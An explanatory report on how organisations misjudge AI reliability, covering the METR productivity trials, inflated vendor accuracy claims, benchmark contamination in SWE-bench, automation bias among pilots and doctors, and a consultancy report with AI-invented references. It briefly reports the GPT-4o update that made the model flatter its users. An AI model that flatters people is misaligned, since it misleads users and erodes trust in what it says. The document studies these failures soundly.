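Researchers rarely measure what people believe about an AI tool at work and then check the belief. The best-known test is METR's randomised trial, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). METR recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their software projects for five years on average. The programmers listed 246 real tasks and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used Cursor with Claude models from early 2025.

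| Source of the figure | Effect of allowing AI on time taken | Time for a task that takes 100 minutes without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast by economists | 39% less | 61 minutes |
| Forecast by machine-learning experts | 38% less | 62 minutes |
| Programmers' forecast | 24% less | 76 minutes |
| Programmers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 80 minutes |
| Measured | 19% more | 119 minutes |

The 95% interval for the measured slowdown is wide, from 2% to 39%, but even its lower end is far from the programmers' estimate. The programmers were fairly good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with correlations of about 0.6 between forecast and actual times. They misjudged the effect of AI, though, and weeks of using it hardly changed their minds.

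The trial measured how programmers misjudged the tool's benefit, which isn't the same as misjudging its reliability. Suppose a tool gives a usable answer 40% of the time, saving 20 minutes, and wastes 15 minutes the rest of the time. The average effect is 0.4 × 20 − 0.6 × 15, a loss of one minute per attempt. A programmer could wrongly expect a gain by overestimating the success rate, or by knowing it is 40% but thinking each failure wastes only five minutes.

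The programmers in the trial may have been closer to the second case. Becker and colleagues report that they accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, so they had plenty of evidence that it was often wrong. They may have failed to add up the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. The AI's low reliability probably contributed to the slowdown, but the trial can't show whether the programmers misjudged that reliability.

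The slowdown may no longer apply. The programmers knew their large, mature projects very well, which left less for AI to add, and the tools have since improved. In a follow-up that began in August 2025, METR (2026) gathered data on more than 800 tasks from 57 programmers. For the ten who had taken part in the original trial, tasks took an estimated 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more). For the 47 new recruits, the estimate was 4% less time (15% less to 9% more).

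METR considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Some programmers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would take 20 hours by hand. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and programmers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long a task had taken. METR thinks that AI probably speeds up programmers more than it did in early 2025, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much more. If METR is right, beliefs that were badly wrong in early 2025 may have been closer to the truth a year later.

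The follow-up doesn't show whether programmers still overestimate the benefit. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of how much more valuable their work had become, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of value of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial. They may also have over-corrected, or have had work that suited AI less. METR had no measured times to compare with these answers, and only about 2% of the people it emailed replied.

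### Who sees failures and who hears about them

An organisation can meet many more novel cases than any of its employees do. Suppose 20 employees each handle 50 cases a month with the same system. In a given month, each has a 74% chance of seeing no novel failure, but the chance that none of them sees one is only about 0.2%. Across their 1,000 cases there would be about 16 failures, six of them novel. The organisation therefore has the evidence it needs, but it is scattered among people who have each seen very little of it. What a manager learns depends on two further steps:

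reported failure rate = actual failure rate × share noticed × share reported

If staff notice half of the 16 failures and report a third of those, the manager hears about two or three. These numbers are invented, but staff have ordinary reasons not to report a failure. Somebody who corrects a wrong answer in a minute may see no point in telling anyone, and somebody who has seen only one odd result can't tell whether colleagues have seen others. Staff may also stop using the tool for tasks it handles badly, and the manager would then hear about fewer failures even though the tool hadn't improved.

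Surveys suggest that many people work around AI tools. Qi and Wang cite a 2026 report by WalkMe in which 54% of workers had bypassed AI tools and done a task by hand in the previous month, while another 33% hadn't used AI at all. They also cite a 2025 survey by GoTo in which 62% of employees considered AI significantly overhyped, although 86% admitted they weren't using it to its full potential. Both companies sell workplace software, and the figures don't show how many people avoided a tool because it had failed.

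They also don't establish a gap between executives and staff, which would require asking both groups about the same system and comparing their answers with its record. Staff also disagree among themselves. Platformer reports that in a PwC survey of almost 50,000 workers, 92% of those who used AI every day said they were more productive than their peers. An executive who hears mostly from enthusiastic users could therefore get too favourable a picture, even if everyone reports honestly.

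METR recommends asking managers or productivity researchers, rather than individual workers, how much value AI adds, because it expects their answers to be more grounded. This is plausible, since a manager can see whether a team is finishing more useful work. But managers may be less able to judge reliability, because the person who corrects an error may be the only one who knows about it.

Even when a warning reaches decision-makers, they may give it less weight than a good test result. OpenAI did this when some expert testers had doubts about the update that made GPT-4o flatter its users.

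## How vendor claims and hype affect adoption

Before an organisation has used an AI system, it has to rely largely on the vendor's claims. Regulators and researchers have found vendors claiming more reliability than they could support. It is harder to establish whether such claims change what organisations buy.

### Claims compared with measurements

Workado, an American company, sold a detector that it claimed could tell AI-written text from human writing with over 98% accuracy. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive advertising, took action against the company. The FTC's *Workado, LLC, f/k/a Content at Scale AI* (2025) cites testing in which the detector was right about 53% of the time on non-academic AI-generated text, compared with 50% for random guessing.

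Workado said it had developed its AI-text detector using a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The FTC alleged that the underlying model had been trained to handle only academic text. Workado's customers mostly wanted to check marketing copy, so the kind of text they routinely checked was new to the detector.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the 53% figure. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz's *FTC's AI Crackdown Continues*. Workado must have reliable evidence for any claim about how well its detectors work, keep that evidence and email customers about the settlement. The order binds only Workado, and the law firm Crowell notes in *FTC Cracks Down on AI Model's AI Detection Claims* (2025) that the standards of evidence for such claims are still developing.

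A Texas case is less clear. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' records. It advertised a "critical hallucination rate" below 0.001% and a "severe hallucination rate" below one in 100,000, which is the same number. In September 2024 the state's attorney general announced a settlement, alleging that the figures were probably inaccurate. Pieces denied this and paid no penalty, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Without an independently measured rate, the case can't show whether the figures were wrong, or by how much.

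Such a low rate is very hard to demonstrate. To be 95% confident that fewer than one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, reviewers would have to check about 300,000 summaries against patients' records and find no severe errors. Pieces had produced 5.4 million summaries, enough for such a check, but the result would also depend on what the reviewers counted as severe. The settlement requires Pieces to explain what its figures mean or have an auditor substantiate them, according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*.

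### Legal research tools

Definitions also matter for legal research tools. Some early users of ChatGPT submitted court papers citing cases that didn't exist. Legal publishers then offered tools based on retrieval-augmented generation, in which software searches a legal database and then gives the documents it finds to a language model along with the lawyer's question. LexisNexis promised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and an executive at Thomson Reuters said the technique reduced hallucinations "to nearly zero".

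For *Hallucination-Free?* (2024), Magesh, Surani and colleagues put 202 questions to three of these tools in spring 2024. They counted an answer as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that didn't support it. They counted an answer as incomplete if the tool declined to answer or gave no citations for its main points.

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of complete answers |
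|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI (LexisNexis) | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research (Thomson Reuters) | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI (Thomson Reuters) | 20% | 62% | 17% | about 45% |

The last column, calculated from the others, matters because Ask Practical Law AI got its low hallucination rate partly by leaving most questions without a complete answer. All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 without a database.

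LexisNexis's promise could still be true in a narrow sense. When Magesh and colleagues asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who never existed, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. They point out that a tool that cited *Brown v. Board of Education* in reply to every question would also meet this standard. Wrongly citing a real case may be more dangerous than inventing one, because a lawyer has to read the case to find the error.

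The first version of the study quoted the executive's "nearly zero" claim about AI-Assisted Research but tested a different product, Ask Practical Law AI, as LawNext's *Stanford will augment its study finding that AI legal research tools hallucinate* (2024) pointed out. Thomson Reuters had refused the researchers access to AI-Assisted Research three times. It gave them access after the first results came out, and when tested, the product had the highest hallucination rate of the three.

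AI-Assisted Research's high error rate may come partly from its longer answers, which averaged 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI. If it had made errors at the same rate per word as Lexis+ AI, about 26% of its answers would have contained an error, so length could explain roughly half of the difference between the two tools' error rates. Even so, longer answers leave users with more text to check.

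These results are out of date as a guide to current products. Lexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw's CoCounsel followed in August, according to LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026). The newer products still make mistakes. beSpacific's *"Hallucinations" by West and Lexis AI?* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a federal appeals court found errors in a brief that a lawyer had prepared with CoCounsel, though one brief is not enough to estimate the error rate. Thomson Reuters' *AI legal research comparison for small law firms* now describes the tool as "Fiduciary-Grade AI", a phrase that doesn't commit the company to any particular error rate.

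A later test gave better results. In July 2025 Vals AI, a company that evaluates AI systems, put 200 questions from large law firms to three specialist tools and ChatGPT. Vals AI's *VLAIR* reports accuracy of 78% to 81% for the specialist tools and 80% for ChatGPT. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving the law of more than one jurisdiction, although ChatGPT's didn't drop. The products and questions differ from those in the Stanford study, so the two tests can't show how much the technology improved.

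Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* noted that the market leaders were missing from the benchmark. Vals lets vendors withdraw before publication, and at least one major vendor took part but didn't want its results made public, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025). Withdrawals can raise the published average even if every product is equally good. Suppose ten products would each get 75% right in the long run. On a test of 200 questions, chance typically moves a score by about three points. If every vendor that scores below 75% withdraws, the remaining scores will average more than 77%.

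These cases don't show how common inflated claims are, because regulators and researchers look into claims they already doubt. Some vendors' figures hold up well, as Epic's did for the second version of its sepsis model.

### How a true figure can mislead

A vendor can mislead buyers without stating anything false, most simply by choosing favourable test cases. Suppose a detector is right 98% of the time on academic text and 53% of the time on everything else. If one in ten of a customer's documents is academic, the detector's accuracy for that customer would be 57.5% (0.1 × 98% + 0.9 × 53%).

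The vendor's choice of comparison also matters. In a press release on Business Wire, Alexi, one of the tools in the Vals test, advertised its 80% accuracy against 71% for lawyers working without AI. The figures are right, but a buyer deciding whether to pay for a specialist tool also needs to know that ChatGPT scored 80%. Alexi's better claim was that it cited valid primary law more often than ChatGPT did.

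Vendors can also raise a score by making repeated attempts. If a system has a 70% chance of answering each of 100 questions correctly, a single run will usually score between 61% and 79%, but the best of ten runs will average about 77%. Some tests count a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds. Under that rule, a system with a 40% chance of solving each task on a single attempt would solve about 92% of them in five attempts (1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 0.92). This is a fair measure for a programmer who can quickly tell which attempt works, but it is misleading for a customer who will see only one answer and can't judge it.

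A score also loses much of its meaning if the test questions were in the system's training data. OpenAI documented this problem for SWE-bench Verified, a coding test on which developers widely reported their models' scores. Each of its 500 problems comes from a fault or request that programmers had already dealt with in a public software project. The model gets a description of the fault or request, along with the old code, and must write a change that passes tests it can't see.

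OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that o3, one of the company's older models, had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 (59.4%). For example, one problem's tests required a function called `get_annotation`, which the problem description never mentioned, so correct solutions that used a different name failed.

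Flaws like these make models look worse than they are. The 82 problems are 16.4% of the test, so a model that solved every other problem and none of these would score 83.6%. The best published score was 80.9%. The audit covered only problems that were difficult for o3, so the share of flawed problems among the other 362 is probably lower than 59.4%.

Contamination, by contrast, raises scores. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a setting called `edit_only`, which the description didn't mention. GPT-5.2's written reasoning shows that it had already learned of the setting from a later version of Django, the software involved. The 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the six-point rise in the best score over the previous six months. A buyer can't tell from the score alone whether that rise came from real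 improvement.

OpenAI also had one of its models question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about the test. Each could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems, and Gemini needed only a problem's identification number to do so. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the problems each model had seen, so nobody can use its results to correct the scores.

A company whose code has never been public should be especially cautious about such scores. Its own problems may be unfamiliar to the model.

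OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited it too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken, and withdraws the recommendation. The best score on the 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only 70% of the tasks were sound, the leading model must have passed some of the broken ones, which is possible because some of the tests accepted incomplete fixes.

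### Why organisations buy

An inflated figure changes a purchase only if an accurate one would have led to a different decision. Suppose a system would process 10,000 documents a year, saving $20 on each one it gets right and costing $100 for each one it gets wrong. The licence costs $100,000. If *p* is the system's accuracy:

annual gain = 10,000 × [20*p* − 100(1 − *p*)] − 100,000

The company breaks even at about 92% accuracy. If the vendor claims 98% and the true accuracy is 90%, the claim leads the company to expect a gain of $76,000 from a purchase that loses $20,000. If the true accuracy is 95%, the company still gains $40,000 by buying, but it gets 500 failures instead of the 200 it expected and may have planned too little checking. An inflated claim can therefore cause over-reliance even when the company would have bought the system anyway.

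Many organisations may not make this calculation at all. Quinn's *42% of Leaders Say AI Claims Are 'Overhyped'* reports a survey of business leaders by the Adaptavist Group, a technology consultancy. In the survey, 42% thought their own company's claims about AI were inflated, while 36% thought their company was realistic. Among the sceptics, 84% said they encouraged their teams to use AI because they felt they should, rather than because they saw specific value in it.

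The sceptics' doubts hardly seem to have affected spending. Over the previous year, 34% of them had spent between £1 million and £10 million on AI, compared with 31% of the leaders who considered their company realistic. In addition, 8% of the sceptics and 6% of the other group had spent over £10 million. This suggests that organisations can adopt AI heavily without their leaders believing the hype. However, Quinn gives no sample size, Adaptavist sells related services, and the question was about the company's own claims, which may differ from the vendor's.

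*The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and colleagues, 2026) is a larger survey from McKinsey, a consultancy that advises companies on AI. It covered 1,719 people in May and June. They came from 97 countries, and 36% worked for organisations with annual revenue above $1 billion, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*. Nearly three-quarters of the respondents who used AI in their own work were executives or senior managers, so the results mostly reflect the views of senior staff.

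AI adoption grew, but reported profits from it did not keep pace. Among organisations that used AI, 44% were scaling it across the business, up from 38% a year earlier. At large organisations, the share scaling AI agents rose from 27% to 40%. Although 80% of respondents said AI had made them personally more productive, only 37% attributed any operating profit to it, about the same as the year before. These answers are all self-reported, and profits may take more than a year to appear.

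Respondents to the survey also overestimated how quickly AI would replace staff. In 2025, 32% expected AI to reduce their organisation's workforce over the following year, but in 2026 only 14% reported that it had. The 552 people who answered both surveys showed the same pattern. Even so, the share expecting cuts in the next year rose to 39%. These figures don't directly measure beliefs about reliability, since a company may keep its staff for many other reasons.

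Forecasts that AI projects will fail need as much caution as forecasts that they will succeed. Futurism reports that Gartner, a research and advisory company, predicts that 40% of AI agent projects will fail because of poor risk controls. Even if the prediction proves right, it won't show that vendors misled buyers, because a buyer can sensibly cancel a project after a fair trial.

The surveys don't show whether vendors' claims caused any of this adoption. An organisation might buy because of an inflated figure, because its competitors are buying, or because the product works. To separate these causes, researchers could show similar buyers different accuracy figures for the same product and compare their choices. They could also study what customers do after a correction. The Workado order makes this possible, because the company had to tell its customers about the settlement. Without such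 evidence, the link between inflated claims and purchases is plausible but weakly supported.

### The vendors' case

Vendors can reply that buyers are free to test their claims in a trial. A trial is a good way to detect a large error in common cases. A marketing firm could have tested Workado's detector on 50 texts whose origin it knew. At its true accuracy of 53%, the detector would have got about 27 right, and almost certainly fewer than 40. But no hospital could have checked Pieces's claimed rate in a trial.

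Buyers are also increasingly able to build software with AI coding tools instead of buying it. In the McKinsey survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying some software for this reason. This option gives buyers more leverage when they ask vendors for evidence. But a company that builds its own software has to test it itself, and may be as optimistic about it as any vendor would be.

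Contracts can also tie payment to results, which would help because buyers can't see quality before they pay. The two hypothetical vendors described earlier both advertise 99% accuracy, but vendor A fails on 1.9% of a buyer's cases and vendor B on 3.9%. If each had to refund $100 per failure, then over 10,000 cases A would refund $19,000 and B would refund $39,000. If they charged the same price, A would keep $20,000 more, which could pay for its extra testing, and B would have a reason to improve or stop bidding.

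This depends on the buyer noticing the failures. A and B fail equally often on routine cases and differ only on novel ones, where staff may find it hardest to recognise a wrong answer. If the buyer notices half of the novel failures, A's advantage falls to $10,000. A fee for every satisfied customer would also reward the vendor of an agent that gives refunds too freely. Refunding the vendor's fee won't cover the loss of a deleted database, so a contract would also need to make the vendor liable for severe losses. Few vendors would want to accept unlimited liability for conditions they can't control.

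Some developers publish limitations that hurt their marketing. OpenAI's two audits undermined scores it had reported for its own models, and LexisNexis said in 2024 that it promised real linked citations, "not perfection". These disclosures are useful, but they can come late. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it only after the February 2026 audit. A general warning that a product can make mistakes is even less useful, because buyers can't tell from it which cases to check. Workado's customers, for example, needed to know that its detector was weak on marketing copy.

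The vendors' best argument is that an imperfect product can be worth buying. In the Vals test, the AI tools fell well short of perfect accuracy but scored higher than lawyers working without them. The lawyers' shorter answers may have lowered their scores, and they still outscored the tools on four of the ten question types, particularly where questions needed context or judgment. A law firm could still gain by using a tool for single-jurisdiction questions and keeping the harder ones for its lawyers. It would also learn how the tool fails before relying on it more widely.

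Whether early adoption pays depends heavily on what failures cost. At 80% accuracy, the document system in the example above would lose $140,000 a year if each failure cost $100, but gain $40,000 if staff could catch and correct each one for $10. Correction costs little when a cited case can't be found, but much more when the case is real and somebody has to read all of it to discover that the court decided the opposite.

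## Whether human checking catches failures in unusual cases

Organisations often respond to doubts about novel cases by keeping a person in charge. For example, a lawyer reads the tool's answer before relying on it, or a nurse decides whether to act on an alarm. This works only if the person catches the failures that occur in unusual cases. That is less likely because of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid's advice, or to do nothing when it gives no warning, despite other evidence to the contrary.

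Over-reliance on an automated aid causes two kinds of error. In an omission error, the aid doesn't flag a problem and the person misses it too. The supervisor in the Uber test car in Tempe, who wasn't watching the road, made something close to this error. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong prompt from the aid without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

### Simulated flights

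*Automation*, a report by Skitka for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights. They used a joystick to keep a moving target centred, watched gauges, and pressed a button when they passed points on a map. Half also had an aid that alerted them when they needed to respond to something. The experimenters warned these students that the aid could be wrong, but said the gauges and other instruments were always right.

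The flights contained 100 events. The aid gave a correct prompt for 88, no prompt for six and a wrong prompt for six.

| Events | Handled correctly with the aid | Handled correctly without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 with a correct prompt | 83.0 | 71.9 |
| 6 with no prompt | 3.6 | 5.8 |
| 6 with a wrong prompt | 2.1 | 6.0 |
| All 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Students with the aid missed about 41% of the events it failed to flag, compared with 3% for students without it. They also followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong prompts, although the correct information was on the same screen.

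Even so, the students with the aid did better overall. The aid raised their success rate by about 13 percentage points on the events it got right and lowered it by about 52 points on the events it got wrong. If those differences stayed the same, the aid would lower their overall success rate once it failed on more than about 20% of events. At its actual failure rate of 12%, it would do net harm if a mistake on one of the 12 unusual events were more than about 1.8 times as harmful as a mistake on one of the other 88.

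These students underestimated the aid. They thought it flagged 81% of events, when it flagged 94%, and their estimate of how accurate its prompts were was too low by a similar amount. Correcting an organisation's beliefs about a system may therefore not be enough to stop its staff from over-relying on it.

In a later experiment by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, two-person crews were as likely as people working alone to miss events that the aid didn't flag (omission errors) and to follow its wrong prompts (commission errors). Training about automation bias reduced commission errors but not omission errors. This is plausible because trained people can learn to question a prompt, but there is no prompt to question when the aid misses an event.

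*Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, describes simulated flights in which professional pilots made both kinds of error. Some later falsely remembered seeing cues they had expected. Telling pilots that they would have to account for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who already felt accountable checked more and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful to begin with.

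### Why a better aid can get less checking

Checking pays less as failures get rarer. If *f* is the chance that the aid is wrong, *d* the chance that a check finds the error, *L* the loss this avoids and *c* the cost of checking:

value of one check = *f* × *d* × *L* − *c*

Suppose a check costs $2 and finds 80% of errors, each of which would cost $100. Checking is worthwhile if the AI system fails on more than 2.5% of cases. At a 5% failure rate, each check saves $2 on average after its cost, but at 1% it loses $1.20. A worker who skims the output of the more reliable system is therefore acting sensibly on average. If that system fails on 30% of novel cases, checking one would save $22 on average, but the worker has to recognise that the case is novel to know that the check is worthwhile.

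People are also more likely to miss errors when errors are rare, even if they are looking for them. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in this work than in a single session containing only those 100 cases, half of which showed cancer. The study didn't involve AI, but people checking a reliable AI system are in a similar position because the errors they are looking for are also rare.

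When a system improves and its checkers become less vigilant, the number of uncaught errors can rise or fall, depending on which errors the system still makes. Suppose again that 2% of 10,000 cases are novel, and that a system fails on 1% of routine cases and 30% of novel ones. It makes 158 errors. If checkers catch 80% of them, about 32 get through, 12 of them in novel cases. A new version fails on only 0.1% of routine cases but still on 30% of novel ones, so it makes about 70 errors. If the checkers relax and catch only 40%, about 42 get through, 36 of them in novel cases. If the new version also failed on only 10% of novel cases, about 18 errors would get through, even with the weaker checking.

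Experiments on automation in general point to a similar trade-off. Onnasch and colleagues (2014) combined 18 experiments that compared lower and higher degrees of automation. More automation went with better routine performance (an average rank correlation of 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1) but worse performance when the automation broke down and people had to take over (−0.34). The losses seemed most likely once the automation moved from analysing information to choosing what to do. Jamieson and Skraaning doubt that such results can predict performance in complex workplaces, which they think differ in kind from simple systems. The trade-off is a reason to test how staff cope with a failure, but a hospital can't use the correlations to predict how many errors its own staff will miss.

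### Doctors given wrong advice

Radiologists also follow wrong advice. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects doctors' diagnoses, describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate how suspicious 50 mammograms looked. The researchers showed them ratings that supposedly came from a new AI product. To build trust, they made the first ten ratings correct. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

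| Radiologists' experience | Correct rating when the suggestion was right | Correct rating when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Extensive | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but the most experienced radiologists still got more than half of these cases wrong. The researchers had invented the suggestions, no patient's care depended on the ratings, and the advice was wrong far more often than a working product's would be. The frequent bad advice doesn't necessarily exaggerate the problem, because it could have made the radiologists more suspicious than usual.

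Sánchez also reviews a smaller study that found omission errors. Ten breast-screening readers from Britain's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI. Among cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate was 71% when they worked alone and 39% when they used the AI. The researchers had deliberately included many AI errors, so these figures don't estimate how much detection would fall in ordinary screening.

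People can over-rely on a colleague too. In another experiment, doctors received the same incorrect advice but were told it came from either an AI or a human expert. It reduced their accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. Replacing an AI system with a colleague's second opinion wouldn't remove the problem if the doctor saw that opinion before forming their own.

Advice from language models has similar effects. Sánchez describes a randomised trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model's suggestions. For half of the doctors, the suggestions in three cases contained serious errors, and these doctors reasoned less accurately than the rest. The course therefore didn't fully protect them. It may have helped, but the trial included no untrained doctors for comparison.

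Doctors can also fail to use good advice. In a trial by Goh and colleagues, 50 doctors diagnosed complex written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 scored 76% and those with only their usual resources 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%. The researchers suggest that doctors may have dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted their first impression, though they didn't test this. If they did, human checking can remove correct answers as well as errors.

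*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (2026) reports that a later trial of GPT-4 found a modest improvement in doctors' performance on patient-care tasks. The paper's own study tested a model that made suggestions during simulated consultations, while the doctor was still gathering information, and found a sign of over-reliance. Written cases may be a poor guide to how such tools perform, because a doctor in a live consultation can test a suggestion by asking the patient another question.

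### Whether doctors lose skill

Bainbridge argued that people who only monitor a process lose the skill to take it over. The best-known recent evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In one randomised trial with 685 patients, the software raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

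Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied how doctors performed without the software after it had become part of their routine. Sánchez summarises their results from four Polish centres, where 19 experienced doctors carried out 1,443 examinations without AI. The share of these examinations in which the doctors found adenomas fell from 28.4% in the three months before the centres introduced AI to 22.4% in the three months after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5).

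This was an observational study that compared two periods, so something other than lost skill could explain the drop. Sánchez mentions seasonal changes, longer-term trends and a different mix of patients. For example, if doctors used the new software mainly for patients who were likely to have adenomas, the patients they examined without it would have had fewer adenomas. The researchers adjusted for some differences between patients and still found a drop, but they couldn't adjust for differences that nobody had recorded.

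A Norwegian trial found no such loss. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 examinations before, during and after a period of AI use. They counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
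| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's rate was significantly different after AI than before. Six doctors did worse at the end, five did better and two stayed about the same.

Both studies may be right. The Polish doctors were still using AI for other patients during the later period, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may disappear once doctors stop using the software. The experienced Norwegian doctors also found no more polyps with AI than without it, so they may never have depended on it.

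The Norwegian result doesn't rule out a loss. The interval for the experienced doctors is consistent with a fall in their rate to about 23%. Three of the inexperienced doctors carried out 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and practice over two years may have hidden some loss in that group. Neither study shows whether doctors would miss unusual growths in particular, since both measured only whether an examination found anything at all.

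### Breast screening in Sweden

The strongest evidence for combining people with AI comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read every mammogram, or to screening with AI. In the AI group, software sorted the mammograms by risk, as *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* explains. One radiologist read those with low or intermediate risk and two read those with high risk. The radiologists could see the software's findings for all of them.

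Sánchez reports that screening with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, while radiologists had 44% fewer readings to do. The higher detection rate is more reassuring because cancers found between screening rounds did not also increase. There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without, which met the trial's test for being no worse. The trial didn't measure deaths from breast cancer or how many of the additional cancers would never have caused harm.

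MASAI is consistent with the experiments on automation bias. The students in the flight simulator also did better overall with their aid, although they missed more of the events it failed to flag. Similarly, radiologists in MASAI may have missed more of the cancers that the software rated as low risk, while finding more than enough other cancers to make up for it. The trial covered one national programme and one AI product, so it is much weaker evidence about an unfamiliar scanner or population.

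MASAI's division of work may explain part of its success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 10,000 women have cancer and the software puts 1,000 women, including 50 of the 60, in the high-risk group. One woman in 20 in that group has cancer, compared with one in 167 overall. If rarity makes cancers harder to spot, radiologists should do better in this group, and two of them look at each image. The other ten cancers are among 9,000 women, or one in 900, and only one radiologist looks at each of those images. Concentrating effort on the women the software rates as high-risk is efficient as long as its ratings are good, but a cancer unlike those in the training data would probably get less attention than before.

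Independent reading deals with this better. In ScreenTrustCAD, a study by Dembrower and colleagues, two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's risk score was high enough, the case went to a conference of radiologists even when neither reader had selected it. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* reports that adding the AI this way outperformed conventional reading.

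The British reader study gives a rough idea of how much independent reading helps. If an AI misses 20% of cancers and readers working alone miss 29% of those, both miss about 6% of all cancers. If the readers see the AI's output and miss 61% of the cancers the AI missed, both miss about 12% of all cancers. But independent reading requires a human to read every image in full and someone to resolve disagreements.

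Whether people catch an AI's errors also depends on how much effort it takes to check its output. A doctor can look at a marked spot on an image in seconds, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes much of the reasoning needed to reach one. Sánchez suggests this may be why AI helped in screening and colonoscopy but not in the trial by Goh and colleagues. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* (2026), a review of AI in medical education, also reports that people defer more to an AI when its output is harder to verify.

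### A report with invented references

People can miss errors even when checking is easy. The Australian government paid Deloitte's Australian firm about $290,000 for a 237-page report on the country's welfare compliance system, and published it in July 2025. The report cited academic works that didn't exist and included an invented quotation from a court judgment (Paoli, 2025, *Deloitte was caught using AI in $290,000 report*). Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that it credited a law professor with a book he had never heard of, on a subject outside her field. Deloitte corrected the report and agreed to a partial refund, but said the errors didn't affect the report's findings.

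In a letter of 2 September, Deloitte (2025) said its staff had used language models at the end of the project to complete and format the citations, and to shorten a summary of a court case. These staff had all received training that stressed checking outputs against the sources. Deloitte said they had reviewed the output as trained, and that the review had corrected some errors but missed others.

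Six weeks later, Deloitte (2025) apologised and said that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The two accounts point to different problems. If staff carried out a proper review, it wasn't enough; otherwise, the failure lay in management, and the case provides little evidence about how well people catch errors when they check. Either way, the firm required staff to check, and the client could reasonably assume that they had.

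Anyone could have found these errors without Rudge's expertise by searching for each book and article in a library catalogue. At two minutes each, checking 150 references would take five hours. Formatting citations probably seemed too routine to justify that time, and an invented reference looks real until somebody tries to find it.

### What the remedies have achieved

Showing a system's uncertainty could direct checkers to the cases that need them. This won't work if its confidence ratings are as uninformative as those of the most accurate agent in the Princeton tests. A general warning helps even less. The students in the flight simulator followed wrong prompts after being told to expect them. Explanations don't reliably help either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that they sometimes increase trust in wrong recommendations.

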